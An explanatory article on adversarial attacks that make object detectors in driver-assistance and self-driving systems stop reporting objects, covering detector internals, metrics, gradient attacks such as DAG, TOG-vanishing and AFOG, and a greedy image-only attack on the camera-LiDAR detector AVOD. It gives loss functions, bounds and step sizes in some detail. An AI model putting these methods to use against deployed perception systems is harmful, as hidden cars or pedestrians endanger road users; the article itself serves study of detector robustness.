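# Raw-pixel disappearance attacks on camera-based and multimodal object detectors

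## How a detector reports an object, and what makes the report vanish

An object detector is a program, usually a neural network, that takes an image and outputs a list of boxes, each with a class, such as "car" or "pedestrian", and a confidence score. Driver-assistance systems, self-driving cars and surveillance cameras rely on detectors. Like other neural networks, detectors can give confident wrong answers when someone computes the right small change to an image, often one that a person wouldn't notice. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example.

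A raw-pixel disappearance attack is one way of exploiting this weakness. It slightly changes the pixel values of a camera image so that the detector stops reporting an object it reported before. The name comes from *Sensor Adversarial Traits* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2021), which tested the attack on a detector that combines a camera with LiDAR, a laser range sensor. "Raw-pixel" refers to the values that enter the detector, not to the RAW files that some cameras save. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) classes such attacks as digital, meaning that the attacker edits the image on its way into the model without altering the scene or the camera.

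### From candidate boxes to the final list

YOLOv3 is a widely used detector, and *TOG* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020) sets out its steps in detail. Given a photograph with one car in it, the network divides the image into grids of several resolutions, and every grid cell produces several candidate boxes. Each candidate has a centre, a width and a height, a probability that the box contains any object, and a probability for each class. The confidence score is the object probability multiplied by the highest class probability, so a box with 0.9 for "object" and 0.8 for "car" scores 0.72.

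Most candidates lie on road or sky and score close to zero. Several lie on the car, because neighbouring cells and different grids all respond to it. Suppose four of these score 0.92, 0.81, 0.55 and 0.30. The detector first drops every box below its detection threshold, so a threshold of 0.5 removes the box at 0.30. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) then removes duplicates by keeping the highest-scoring box of a class and deleting the others that overlap it strongly. Only the box at 0.92 remains, so the final list contains one car.

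The threshold is a chosen setting that varies between papers. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) gives 0.25 as the default for YOLO v2, while *Universal Multi-view Black-box Attack against Object Detectors via Layout Optimization* (2024) uses 0.5. A car that scores 0.4 would be reported at the first threshold but not at the second, even without an attack.

One-stage detectors such as YOLO predict boxes and classes together. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions that may hold an object, then classify each region and refine its position (Padilla, Passos and colleagues, 2021, *A Comparative Analysis of Object Detection Metrics with a Companion Open-Source Toolkit*). Some newer detectors, such as DETR, do not use non-maximum suppression (NMS).

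### Overlap, precision, recall and mAP

The usual measure of how strongly two boxes overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area they share divided by the total area they cover. For example, if two boxes are each 100 pixels wide and 50 tall, and one sits 20 pixels to the right of the other, they share 80 × 50 = 4,000 pixels and together cover 6,000, so their IoU is 0.67. For three-dimensional boxes, volume replaces area. Inside the detector, NMS uses IoU to compare predicted boxes with each other. In an evaluation, researchers use it to compare a predicted box with the ground truth, the box that an annotator drew around the real object, and they count a match only above a chosen IoU, often 0.5.

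Matching boxes to real objects makes it possible to count the detector's errors. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. If a scene holds ten cars and the detector reports nine boxes, eight of them correct, precision is 8/9 and recall is 8/10. Lowering the threshold lets more boxes through, which usually raises recall and lowers precision.

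Average precision (AP) avoids picking a single confidence threshold. The evaluator ranks the boxes of a class by confidence, works down the ranking, plots precision against recall and takes the area under the curve. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of this over classes, and often also over several IoU requirements, from 0.5 to a stricter 0.95. Some papers use the terms differently. Nguyen and colleagues include the average over classes in AP and use "mAP" only for the average over IoU requirements. Benchmarks also differ in how they match boxes. KITTI, a driving dataset recorded in Germany, uses IoU, while the larger nuScenes accepts a prediction if its centre is close enough to the real object's centre (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2022, *3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*).

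A detector's mAP falls when it starts missing objects, but also when it reports objects that aren't there or puts boxes in the wrong place, so a drop in mAP alone doesn't show that any detections disappeared.

### What counts as a disappearance

An attacker adds a perturbation δ to a clean image x. A car has disappeared if the final list for x contains a box that matches the car and the final list for x + δ contains none. If the detector already missed a distant car in the clean image, the attacker should get no credit for its absence.

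It isn't enough to push down the one box on the final list. In the example above, an attacker who drags the top box from 0.92 to 0.45 has achieved nothing, because NMS no longer has a reason to delete the box at 0.81, and that one now takes its place. The attacker has to bring every candidate that could stand for the car below the threshold. If B is the set of those candidates, s_b is the score of candidate b and τ is the threshold, the goal is:

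max over b in B of s_b(x + δ) < τ

Park and colleagues state their goal this way. *Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors* (2019) describes the same obstacle in two-stage detectors. If an attack perturbs only some of the proposed boxes, the detector may select new candidates and still give the correct result.

Several other failures resemble disappearance. In a mislabelling attack, the box stays in place but its label changes, for example from "car" to "umbrella". The detector still reports something there, though an evaluation that counts only cars will record a miss. Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, treat a displaced box as a separate outcome called translation, in which the box disappears from the real position and a false one appears some distance away. For a car's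 planning software, this may be just as dangerous as a missing object, but the detector still reports a car. The literature doesn't consistently separate these failures from disappearance, and Nguyen and colleagues list an attack that shrinks boxes under "object vanishing". Spoofing is the reverse of disappearance, since it adds an object to the list where none exists.

An adversarial patch can also make objects disappear. It is a visible pattern confined to one region, like a sticker, and the attacker can change the pixels there by any amount. A raw-pixel attack may spread its change over the whole image, but it tries to keep that change small.

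Ordinary blur and noise, such as rain on the lens, can also make a detector miss a car, but they aren't fitted to the detector as an attack is. That fitting matters a great deal. When Park and colleagues pasted patches of random noise onto vehicles as a baseline, no vehicles disappeared.

### How a gradient picks the pixels

Training a network holds the images fixed and adjusts the weights, the network's internal numbers, to reduce its errors. Chow and colleagues describe their attack as the reverse of this process, because it holds the weights fixed and adjusts the image. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for training networks, can also compute the gradient of a score with respect to the pixels in a single backward pass. This gradient is a list with one entry per pixel value, and each entry gives the rate at which the score rises as that value increases. To lower the score, the attacker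 decreases the pixel values with positive entries and increases those with negative ones.

A toy image of four grey pixels shows the arithmetic. Let the pixel values be (120, 64, 200, 90) on a scale from 0 to 255, let the car's score be 0.68 with a threshold of 0.5, and let the score's gradient be (0.03, −0.01, 0.02, −0.04). To a first approximation, the score changes by the sum of each pixel's change times its gradient entry. Moving every pixel by 2 in the direction that lowers the score gives δ = (−2, +2, −2, +2) and a change of −2 × (0.03 + 0.01 + 0.02 + 0.04) = −0.20. The score falls to 0.48, which is below the threshold, so the detector no longer reports the car.

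How big was that change? There are two common answers. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, the ordinary straight-line distance between two images. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. The perturbation above has an L2 norm of √(4 + 4 + 4 + 4) = 4 and an L-infinity norm of 2. Other perturbations with the same L2 norm look quite different:

| Perturbation δ | L2 | L-infinity | New score |
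|---|---|---|---|
| (−2, +2, −2, +2) | 4 | 2 | 0.48 |
| (0, 0, 0, +4) | 4 | 4 | 0.52 |
| (−2.19, +0.73, −1.46, +2.92) | 4 | 2.92 | 0.46 |

The bottom row changes each pixel in proportion to its gradient entry, which is best when the L2 norm is limited. When the L-infinity norm is limited instead, it is best to change every pixel by the full allowance and use only the sign of its gradient entry to choose the direction, as in the top row. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced this as the fast gradient sign method, for fooling image classifiers.

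Real images have far more than four pixels, which helps the attacker because many tiny effects on the score can add up to a large one. *Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2021) gives the size of KITTI's camera images as 466,240 pixels each, or about 1.4 million values at three colour values per pixel. Changing each of those values by 2 gives an L2 norm of roughly 2,365, compared with 4 for the toy image, although no single value moved any further. An L2 figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the image size, the pixel scale and whether the researchers averaged over pixels.

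### A fixed bound or a price on distortion

An attacker can keep the change small in two ways. One is to set a perturbation bound ε, the largest change allowed under a stated norm, and lower the scores as far as possible within it. Because a real score doesn't follow the straight-line approximation for long, attackers normally take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) does this for classifiers, clipping the image after every step so that no value strays more than ε from the original. For a detection score s and a step size α, the update is:

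x_new = clip(x_old − α · sign(gradient of s at x_old))

With ε = 8 on the 0-to-255 scale (about 0.031 on a 0-to-1 scale), the attack can change each pixel value by at most 8. If the detector still reports the car under that limit, the attack has failed.

The alternative sets no ceiling and charges for distortion instead. Park and colleagues add up the scores of the candidate boxes and the L2 distance from the clean image, and minimise the total:

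sum over b in B of s_b(x + δ) + λ · ‖δ‖₂

The distortion weight λ sets the price. If it is high, the perturbation stays faint but the car may survive; if it is low, the car is likelier to vanish and the change is likelier to show. Park and colleagues find λ by binary search, which homes in on a value by repeatedly halving the range. (They print this weight as ε, which invites confusion with a bound.)

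The success rate means something different in each design. Under a fixed bound, it measures the share of cars that vanish when the changes are limited to a given size. Under a distortion weight, the attack can make larger changes to hide a difficult car, so the success rate is hard to interpret unless the size of the changes is reported with it.

All of this requires gradients, so it depends on the attacker's access to the model. A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and weights and can compute gradients through it. A black-box attacker has neither the weights nor the gradients, but may still be able to send the detector images and see its outputs.

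### LiDAR, radar and three ways to combine them with a camera

A camera records colour and brightness in fine detail, along with the direction of whatever it images, but it doesn't measure distance. LiDAR measures distance by timing the return of laser pulses, which gives a cloud of points, each with a position in three dimensions. The cloud thins out quickly with range. Wang and colleagues note that in KITTI an object more than 60 metres away typically gets fewer than 10 LiDAR points but still covers more than 400 image pixels. Radar uses radio waves to measure distance, horizontal angle and, through the Doppler effect, speed towards or away from the sensor. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) point out in *SoK* that radar works well in fog and rain but has a much coarser resolution.

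When distance is available, a detector can report a 3D box, which gives an object's centre in space, its length, width and height, and its heading. A multimodal, or fused, detector combines data from a camera and another sensor to produce these boxes, and it can be built in three main ways.

A cascade uses the camera to propose objects and LiDAR to refine the proposals. An image detector draws a 2D box around the car. The system extends that box into 3D space as a frustum, a pyramid with its tip cut off, and looks for the car only among the LiDAR points inside. This reduces the search but makes the result depend on the image detector. If it draws no box, the system never searches the car's LiDAR points, however clearly they outline it. Park and colleagues excluded cascades from their study for this reason, calling them trivially vulnerable to attacks on the image.

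Feature-level fusion combines the sensor data earlier. One part of the network turns the image into feature maps, which are grids of numbers that encode edges, textures and shapes, and another part does the same for the LiDAR points. The network combines the two sets of maps and predicts boxes from the result. AVOD, the detector that Park and colleagues attacked, works this way. A perturbed image can change the combined features, even though it can't delete the LiDAR features.

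Decision-level fusion runs a complete detector on each sensor and merges the results. A typical rule projects the LiDAR detector's 3D box onto the image and pairs it with a camera box if their IoU is high enough. *CLOCs* (2020) merges the candidates before NMS, so a low-scoring box from one sensor can still count if a box from the other supports it. If the camera's box vanishes, the system loses the object when its merging rule requires a box from both sensors, but keeps it when a box from either is enough.

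Authors use different names for these designs. Wang and colleagues call AVOD "early" fusion, but Khan and colleagues use that label for combining raw or low-level sensor data. *CLOCs* uses "deep" fusion for networks that mix intermediate features.

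## Attacks on detectors that use only a camera image

### Dense Adversary Generation

One of the earliest attacks on object detectors made them mislabel objects, with no attempt to make the objects disappear. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, called it Dense Adversary Generation (DAG) and aimed it at the two-stage detector Faster R-CNN. DAG gives each region proposal n, whose correct class is c_n, a randomly chosen wrong class w_n, and then minimises this sum:

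sum over n of [ f_n(c_n) − f_n(w_n) ]

Here f_n(c) is the proposal's raw score for class c, so a lower sum means lower scores for the correct labels relative to the wrong ones. At each iteration, the attack ignores proposals that already have a wrong label, computes the gradient for the rest, and scales the step so that no pixel value changes by more than 0.5 on the 0-to-255 scale. It stops when every proposal has a wrong label or after 150 iterations. DAG keeps its changes small by taking tiny steps and stopping early, without using a perturbation bound ε or a distortion weight λ.

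Perturbing an image produces new proposals, which the detector may still classify correctly. Xie and colleagues therefore attacked so many proposals that any new one would probably lie within a few pixels of one they had attacked. The proposal network runs its own NMS, which normally deletes a proposal if its IoU with a higher-scoring one exceeds 0.70. They raised that limit to 0.90 while computing the perturbation, which kept more near-duplicates and increased the number of proposals per image from about 300 to about 3,000.

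Xie and colleagues tested DAG on PASCAL VOC 2007, a dataset of everyday photographs with 20 object classes. The attack lowered the mAP of four versions of Faster R-CNN from between 58.70% and 72.07% to between 1.95% and 5.92%. They also shuffled the rows and columns of each perturbation, which preserves the size of the changes but destroys their pattern. One detector's mAP fell from 69.14% to 5.92% under the real perturbation, but only to 68.68% under the shuffled one.

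These low scores mostly reflect wrong labels, which the attack was designed to produce. DAG also needs a proposal stage, so it can't directly attack a one-stage detector such as YOLO.

### TOG and the objectness score

TOG, short for "targeted adversarial objectness gradient", removes both limitations. It works on one-stage and two-stage detectors, and one of its variants, TOG-vanishing, is built specifically to make objects disappear. Chow and colleagues derive it from the loss that trains the detector. For YOLOv3, the training loss has four parts:

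L = L_obj + w₁ · L_noobj + w₂ · L_loc + L_prob

L_obj penalises low objectness (the probability that a box contains any object) in boxes responsible for a real object. L_noobj penalises high objectness in all other boxes. L_loc penalises errors in position and size, L_prob penalises errors in class, and w₁ and w₂ are fixed weights.

During training, the loss compares the detector's output with the boxes that annotators drew. TOG-vanishing replaces those boxes with an empty list. Now no candidate box is responsible for an object, so L_obj, L_loc and L_prob are all zero. Only L_noobj remains, and leaving out its constant weight, the attack minimises:

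L_vanish(x′) = − sum over all candidates i of log(1 − C_i(x′))

C_i is the objectness of candidate i in the perturbed image x′. A candidate with an objectness of 0.9 adds 2.30 to this sum, while one at 0.05 adds only 0.05, so most of the loss comes from boxes that the detector was likely to report. The sum covers every candidate, which in YOLOv3 means 10,647 boxes for a 416 × 416 image. The attacker therefore doesn't have to choose which boxes to include, as in DAG, and the attack also suppresses near-duplicates that NMS would otherwise keep once the highest-scoring box is gone.

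Lowering objectness removes boxes of every class because YOLOv3 multiplies objectness by the class probability to get a box's confidence score. Class probabilities cannot exceed 1, so the score cannot exceed the objectness. If the attack lowers objectness to 0.1, the box scores at most 0.1, even if its "car" probability is 1. If an attacker lowered only the "car" probability, the probabilities of other classes could still rise, and the detector might label the same box a truck.

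The attack minimises L_vanish by starting from the clean image and taking small steps based on the sign of the gradient. After each step, it clips the image to within ε of the original. Chow and colleagues use ε = 0.031, a step size α of 0.008 and at most 10 iterations, with pixel values on a 0-to-1 scale. On the 0-to-255 scale, the step is about 2 and the limit about 8. A value that moves in the same direction every time therefore reaches the limit at the fourth step, and the later steps mainly correct values whose gradient has changed sign.

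*Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020), a second paper by Chow, Liu and colleagues, tested TOG-vanishing on three detector families: YOLOv3, Faster R-CNN and SSD. SSD is a one-stage detector, like YOLOv3. The names in brackets are backbones, the parts of the network that extract features from the image. COCO is a dataset of everyday photographs, like VOC, but with 80 classes.

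| Detector | Dataset | Clean mAP (%) | mAP under TOG-vanishing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (Darknet53) | VOC | 83.43 | 0.32 |
| YOLOv3 (MobileNetV1) | VOC | 71.84 | 0.36 |
| SSD300 | VOC | 76.11 | 5.54 |
| SSD512 | VOC | 79.83 | 6.23 |
| Faster R-CNN | VOC | 67.37 | 0.14 |
| YOLOv3 (Darknet53) | COCO | 54.16 | 0.41 |

SSD holds up slightly better than the other detectors, probably because it has no separate objectness score. It treats "background" as one more class, so the attacker has no single multiplier to push down.

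These mAP figures alone don't show that objects disappeared, since TOG's fabrication variant, which fills the image with false objects, reduces the mAP of the first detector in the table to 0.25%. Counting the reported boxes gives better evidence. Chow and colleagues did this for YOLOv3, SSD512 and Faster R-CNN over a range of detection thresholds. The vanishing variant greatly reduced the number of boxes at every threshold, whereas the fabrication variant greatly increased it.

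TOG-vanishing computes a new perturbation for every image. On a desktop graphics card, this took 0.37 seconds for YOLOv3 with the MobileNetV1 backbone, which is too slow for live video. Chow and colleagues therefore trained a universal perturbation, a single δ that makes objects vanish from any image. Training it on 12,800 images took 8 hours for that detector, but adding it to a new image took only 0.00136 seconds. The universal perturbation was less effective, lowering the detector's mAP from 72.51% to 20.44%, while perturbations fitted to each image lowered it to 0.58%. For SSD512, the universal perturbation lowered mAP from 79.83% to 46.17%.

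Resizing also weakens a perturbation. Chow and colleagues tested this with the untargeted version of TOG, in which any kind of error counts as success. Perturbations computed for YOLOv3 at 416 × 416 pixels reduced the mAP to 0.56% at that size. Shrinking the images to 352 × 352 raised the mAP to 25.26%, still far below the 82.71% that the detector reached on clean images of that size. Using the perturbations against a different detector usually weakened the attack much more.

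The second paper also ran untargeted TOG and DAG on the same Faster R-CNN. TOG reduced mAP to 2.64% and DAG to 3.56%, but DAG changed the images much less. Its images had a structural similarity of 0.999 to the originals, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.862 for TOG. TOG's loss does not favor smaller changes within the allowed bound, so TOG tends to use the full bound. DAG took almost five times as long as TOG, at 7.99 seconds per image.

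### Stopping at a chosen distortion

Pham, Vuong and colleagues (2024), in *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors*, let the attacker decide in advance how much distortion to accept. Their update is:

x_next = x_now + α · (gradient of L at x_now) · M

L is the detector's whole training loss, covering position, objectness and class, and the plus sign means the attack increases it. M is a mask that is zero outside the boxes the detector currently reports, so the attack changes pixels only on detected objects. Unlike TOG, which uses only the sign of each gradient entry, this attack also uses its size, so pixels with more influence on the loss change more. After each step, the attack runs the detector again and redraws the mask. It stops when no boxes remain, or when it reaches the maximum number of iterations or the attacker's target for distortion or success.

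The distortion measure is one minus the normalised cross-correlation of the two images:

D(x, x′) = 1 − Σ(x_i − m)(x′_i − m′) / √( Σ(x_i − m)² · Σ(x′_i − m′)² )

Here m and m′ are the average pixel values of the clean and perturbed images. D is zero when the images are identical, but also when they differ only by a uniform change in brightness, such as adding 50 to every value without clipping any at the top of the scale. Unlike ε, a limit on D doesn't cap the change to any single pixel, so a distortion of "10%" can't be translated into a value of ε.

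Pham and colleagues studied this trade-off on YOLOv8, which comes in five sizes. Attacks allowed up to 10% distortion had success rates above 80%, and raising the limit further added little. Larger models were harder to fool. For one photograph of a bear, the attack needed a distortion of 0.0004 on the smallest model and 0.0564 on the largest, which made the change to the image easier to see.

On COCO, the attack reduced the mAP of every detector tested to 0.30% or less. The five YOLOv8 models fell from between 25.04% and 40.02% to 0.06% or less. Faster R-CNN fell from 27.90% to 0.10%, RetinaNet (another one-stage detector) from 22.90% to 0.30%, and a detector with a Swin-T transformer backbone from 32.47% to 0.10%.

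Raising the whole training loss can eventually make objects disappear, but it also rewards wrong labels and misplaced boxes. In one published example, the detector first reported the wrong objects and stopped reporting any only at iteration 90, with a threshold of 0.50. At a threshold of 0.25, it was still reporting inaccurate boxes. An image in which an orange's box lay inside a person's box took about 580 iterations.

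The success rates in the paper's comparison tables also need careful reading, because they measure the relative fall in mAP, not the share of objects that vanished. For instance, a drop from 33.26% to 2.93% counts as 91.19% success. In one of those tables, DAG lowers a two-stage detector's mAP only from 70.10% to 64.00%, which is hard to reconcile with the fall from 69.14% to 5.92% that Xie and colleagues reported for Faster R-CNN. The paper's claim that its attack works more consistently than DAG across detector types is based partly on that smaller drop.

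### When queries replace dense boxes

Many recent detectors follow DETR (Detection Transformer), introduced in 2020, and no longer produce thousands of overlapping boxes. A backbone turns the image into a grid of features. An encoder then updates each grid position with information from the others using attention, a weighted average whose weights the network computes from the image. Finally, a decoder takes a fixed set of learned queries, 100 in the original DETR, and uses the encoder's output to predict one box per query, with class probabilities that include a "no object" class. Training matches each real object to exactly one query and trains the remaining queries to predict "no object", so the detector produces few duplicates and doesn't need NMS.

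DETR has no separate objectness score, which is TOG's most convenient target. The nearest equivalent is the "no object" probability. A query's class probabilities add up to 1, so raising "no object" to 0.95 leaves only 0.05 for all the real classes together. The attacker also doesn't have to suppress many near-duplicate predictions around each car, although another query could still detect the car. All the queries use the same encoder output, so damaging it can affect every one of them.

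Older attacks transfer poorly to DETR when the attacker computes them on a substitute model. Used this way, DAG lowers DETR's mAP from 42.1% to 28.6%. However, *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers* (Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu, 2024) reports that when the attacker has direct access to the transformer's gradients, DETR is vulnerable even to standard gradient attacks designed for image classifiers. The paper also introduces an attack that uses the losses from DETR's intermediate decoder layers as well as its final output, though this attack mainly aims to cause wrong labels.

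The clearest test of disappearance on these detectors comes from Yahn, Tekin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers*. Their attack, AFOG, builds the perturbed image from two parts:

x′ = clip(x + A · P)

P is a perturbation, and A is a map of weights that strengthen or weaken P at each pixel. (Yahn and colleagues call A an "attention map", but it is separate from the transformer's own attention.) AFOG uses the gradient to update both at every iteration. The weights usually concentrate on the main objects at first and later spread to their surroundings, in one case to the sky above a boat. The mask that Pham and colleagues use would exclude such pixels.

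Any wrong class or misplaced box counts as a success for standard AFOG. Its vanishing variant, AFOG-V, replaces the target with an empty list, as TOG does. Both run for 10 iterations, with ε again about 0.031. AFOG-V produced a lower mAP than standard AFOG on 11 of the 12 transformer detectors that Yahn and colleagues tested.

A newer attack goes straight for the encoder. Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Corrupting Attention*, first run the detector on the clean image and note which grid positions lie inside its reported boxes. For each of those positions t, they take the raw attention scores Z_ts that it gives to every position s and choose a corrupted set of scores Z*_ts to replace them. The attack then looks for a perturbation within ε that minimises the average of:

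( Z_ts(x + δ) − Z*_ts )²

The simplest corruption, called dispersion, sets every target score to zero. Each object position then attends equally to the whole grid, so all object positions receive the same averaged information. The loss doesn't include the detector's output, but with ε = 8/255 and 10 iterations, dispersion still lowered DETR's mAP from 42.1% to 0.97%, while random noise within the same bound lowered it only to 39.9%. Reversing the order of the attention scores, shuffling them, or moving the peak to the least-attended position also brought the mAP below 3%.

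The next table compares the two attacks. The DINO detectors are descendants of DETR in which each position attends to only a few sampled points.

| Detector | Clean mAP (%) | AFOG (%) | AFOG-V (%) | Attention dispersion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 42.1 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 0.97 |
| DETR, ResNet-101 | 43.5 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 0.93 |
| DINO, ResNet-50 | 49.2 | 5.3 | 1.5 | 4.18 |
| DINO, ConvNeXt | 55.4 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 3.98 |
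| DINO, Swin-L | 56.8 | 7.3 | 2.4 | 4.73 |

Jayasundara and colleagues compare their attack with eleven earlier ones, including standard AFOG but not AFOG-V, and conclude that theirs is the strongest so far. The results support this for the two DETR models, but AFOG-V does more damage than dispersion on the three DINO models. The choice of corruption also matters, since reversing the order of the scores lowers the Swin-L model to 1.44%, below AFOG-V's 2.4%.

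AFOG-V is the more relevant of the two to disappearance attacks, because its loss is lowest when the detector finds no objects. Scrambling attention could lower mAP just as much by misplacing or mislabeling boxes.

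## The raw-pixel disappearance attack on AVOD, a camera-LiDAR detector

A camera-only detector relies entirely on the image, but a fused detector also receives a LiDAR scan, which still records the car however an attacker changes the image. In *Crafting Adversarial Examples on 3D Object Detection Sensor Fusion Models*, Park, Chen and Mao (2020) tested whether changing the image alone could hide the car from AVOD, a fused detector. In 2021, Park and colleagues reported that AVOD was vulnerable to this disappearance attack, to spoofing and to a universal patch, all of which changed only the image.

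Both papers attack AVOD (Aggregate View Object Detection). *Joint 3D Proposal Generation and Object Detection from View Aggregation* (Ku, Mozifian and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for self-driving cars.

### AVOD's two stages

AVOD takes one colour image and one LiDAR scan. It converts the scan into a bird's-eye-view map, a grid seen from above that covers 80 metres from side to side and 70 metres ahead in cells 0.1 metres wide. Each cell holds six numbers. Five record the height of the highest point in each of five horizontal slices between the ground and 2.5 metres above it, and the sixth rises with the number of points in the cell. Two networks of the same design then process the map and the image separately, and each produces a feature map at the full resolution of its input.

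The first stage proposes places where an object might be. It starts from anchors, which are template boxes of typical object sizes, spaced every 0.5 metres over the ground. AVOD discards every anchor that contains no LiDAR points, which leaves 80,000 to 100,000 per scene. It projects each remaining anchor onto both feature maps, crops the matching region from each, resizes both crops to a 3 × 3 grid and averages them element by element. A small network uses this average to compute an objectness score and adjust the anchor's position and size. NMS removes near-duplicates, and the 300 highest-scoring proposals go on to the second stage, or 1,024 when detecting pedestrians and cyclists.

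The second stage determines what each proposal contains. It crops the two feature maps again, this time resizing the crops to 7 × 7, and averages them in the same way. A larger network then outputs the final 3D box, its heading and its class scores. A final round of NMS deletes any box whose IoU with a higher-scoring box exceeds 0.01, so the remaining boxes can barely overlap. Such a strict limit makes sense in a view from above, since two cars can't occupy the same patch of road. *Multi-View 3D Object Detection Network for Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2016) gives this reason for a similar limit of 0.05 in MV3D, an earlier camera-LiDAR detector.

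The averaging step lets the image affect the result at both stages. Suppose the LiDAR feature at some position is 4 and the image feature is 2, so the fused feature is 3. If a perturbation lowers the image feature to 0, the fused feature falls to 2, even though the LiDAR feature hasn't changed. AVOD also can't discard a suspicious image and use LiDAR alone. *On the Role of Sensor Fusion for Object Detection* (2021) notes that the standard design needs data from both sensors to detect anything, and modifies the network to work with only one.

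AVOD was a strong detector for its time, with an AP of 71.88% for cars of moderate difficulty on KITTI's test set, compared with 70.39% for F-PointNet, a cascaded detector. Unlike F-PointNet, AVOD doesn't need a 2D image detector to find the car first, so it is a harder target for an attack on the image.

KITTI provides 7,481 labelled training samples, each a camera image with its matching LiDAR scan. When Chen and colleagues built MV3D, KITTI's test server evaluated only 2D detection, so they split the labelled samples roughly in half for training and validation. Ku and colleagues did the same for AVOD. The standard version of this split has 3,712 training samples and 3,769 validation samples.

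### What the attack minimises

The attack minimises the total described earlier, which is the summed scores of the boxes around the object plus λ times the L2 size of the perturbation. It changes only the image x and leaves the LiDAR scan as recorded. With λ = 0.01, for example, increasing the L2 size by 10 adds 0.1 to the total, so the total falls only if the summed scores drop by more than 0.1.

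The right λ differs from car to car, so the attacker finds it by binary search. Suppose the detector still finds the car at λ = 0.08 but misses it at 0.04. The attacker next tries the midpoint, 0.06, then 0.07 if the detector misses the car or 0.05 if it finds it. The search converges on the largest penalty λ at which the attack still works, which should give a perturbation close to the faintest one that hides the car.

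Park, Chen and Mao put the weight on the other term. Writing their weight as c, they minimise:

c · (sum over b in B of s_b(x + δ)) + ‖δ‖₂

The two versions of the objective are equivalent. Dividing the second by c doesn't change which δ minimizes it, and turns it into the first with λ = 1/c, so c = 25 corresponds to λ = 0.04. The only practical difference is that strengthening the attack means raising c but lowering λ.

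The 2020 form is closer to the original, the Carlini-Wagner attack on image classifiers from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). That attack also adds a weighted score term to the distortion, though it squares the L2 distance. The manual *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) describes the attack's binary search as looking for the smallest c at which the attack succeeds, and the toolbox's software stops searching once c passes an upper limit.

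The two attacks also measure the score differently. The Carlini-Wagner attack uses raw class scores, whereas Park, Chen and Mao use probabilities, which AVOD computes from the raw scores with a softmax function so that they add up to 1. A probability near 1 changes little when the raw scores change. With two classes, "car" and "background", the probability p changes at a rate of p(1 − p) as the gap between their raw scores changes. That rate is 0.25 at p = 0.5, but about 0.07 at p = 0.92 and 0.001 at p = 0.999. The gradient is therefore smallest when the detector's confidence is highest. TOG-vanishing avoids this problem because its logarithmic loss changes at a rate of p as the gap changes, so the gradient is largest for the most confident boxes.

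### Why the attack targets the second stage

AVOD's design makes the first stage a poor alternative target for attacks on cars. Such an attack would try to stop that stage from proposing the car at all.

One obstacle to attacking the first stage is that it has no fixed score threshold. It ranks the proposals and keeps the top 300. Ku and colleagues found that the 10 highest-ranked proposals per scene covered 86% of cars, and that the top 50 covered 91%. An attacker would have to push every proposal on a car from near the top of this ranking to below 300th place, among proposals that contain only background such as road, hedge and wall. In the second stage, the attacker only has to bring the car's scores below the detection threshold.

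The other obstacle is that AVOD can produce good car proposals from LiDAR alone. When Ku and colleagues trained a version whose first stage used only LiDAR features, its AP stayed at 74.1% for cars but fell from 39.5% to 32.6% for pedestrians and from 41.6% to 32.2% for cyclists. Corrupted image features might still harm detection in the normal version, which has learned to use them.

The attacker's assumed access also points to the second stage. Park, Chen and Mao assume a white-box attacker who can compute gradients through the whole model but can't see any values from before the final post-processing or change any step of the model, including NMS. The attacker therefore sees only the second stage's final list of boxes. In DAG, by contrast, Xie and colleagues loosened NMS.

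### Attacking one visible box at a time

The attacker has to suppress every box in B, but the final NMS leaves at most one of several overlapping boxes on the list. Under these restrictions, the attacker can't see the scores of the others, so it can't include them in the sum.

Park, Chen and Mao get around this with a greedy algorithm, one that always deals with the biggest obstacle currently in sight:

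1. Start with no perturbation, δ = 0.
2. Run AVOD on the perturbed image and the original LiDAR scan, and take the highest-scoring box on the final list.
3. Adjust δ to minimise the objective for that box.
4. Run AVOD again. If it still detects the object, return to step 2 with whichever box is now at the top. Otherwise, stop.

Suppose that AVOD places three overlapping boxes on a car, with scores of 0.92 for A, 0.85 for B and 0.70 for C. The code that Ku and colleagues (2018) released with AVOD uses a score threshold of 0.1 in its example evaluation, so take that as the detection threshold. The scores after the first row are invented, but they show how the attack proceeds:

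| Moment in the attack | A | B | C | Box on the final list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.70 | A |
| After lowering A | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.66 | B |
| After lowering B | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.61 | C |
| After lowering C | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.37 | A |
| After several more rounds | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.08 | none |

At first, the attacker sees only A, because NMS has deleted B and C for overlapping it. Lowering A's score to 0.71 puts it below B's, so NMS now keeps B and deletes A. The attacker then lowers B's score, which brings C to the top, and lowering C's score brings back A. The attacker never sees two of the boxes at once, but the highest score still falls from 0.92 to 0.78, then 0.61, then 0.44, and eventually all three boxes are below the threshold.

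This works because the boxes cover nearly the same part of the image, so the second stage computes their scores from nearly the same features. A change that lowers A's score will usually lower B's and C's somewhat too, as in the table. If the boxes depended on unrelated pixels, lowering B's score could let A's rise again, and the attack might alternate between them indefinitely.

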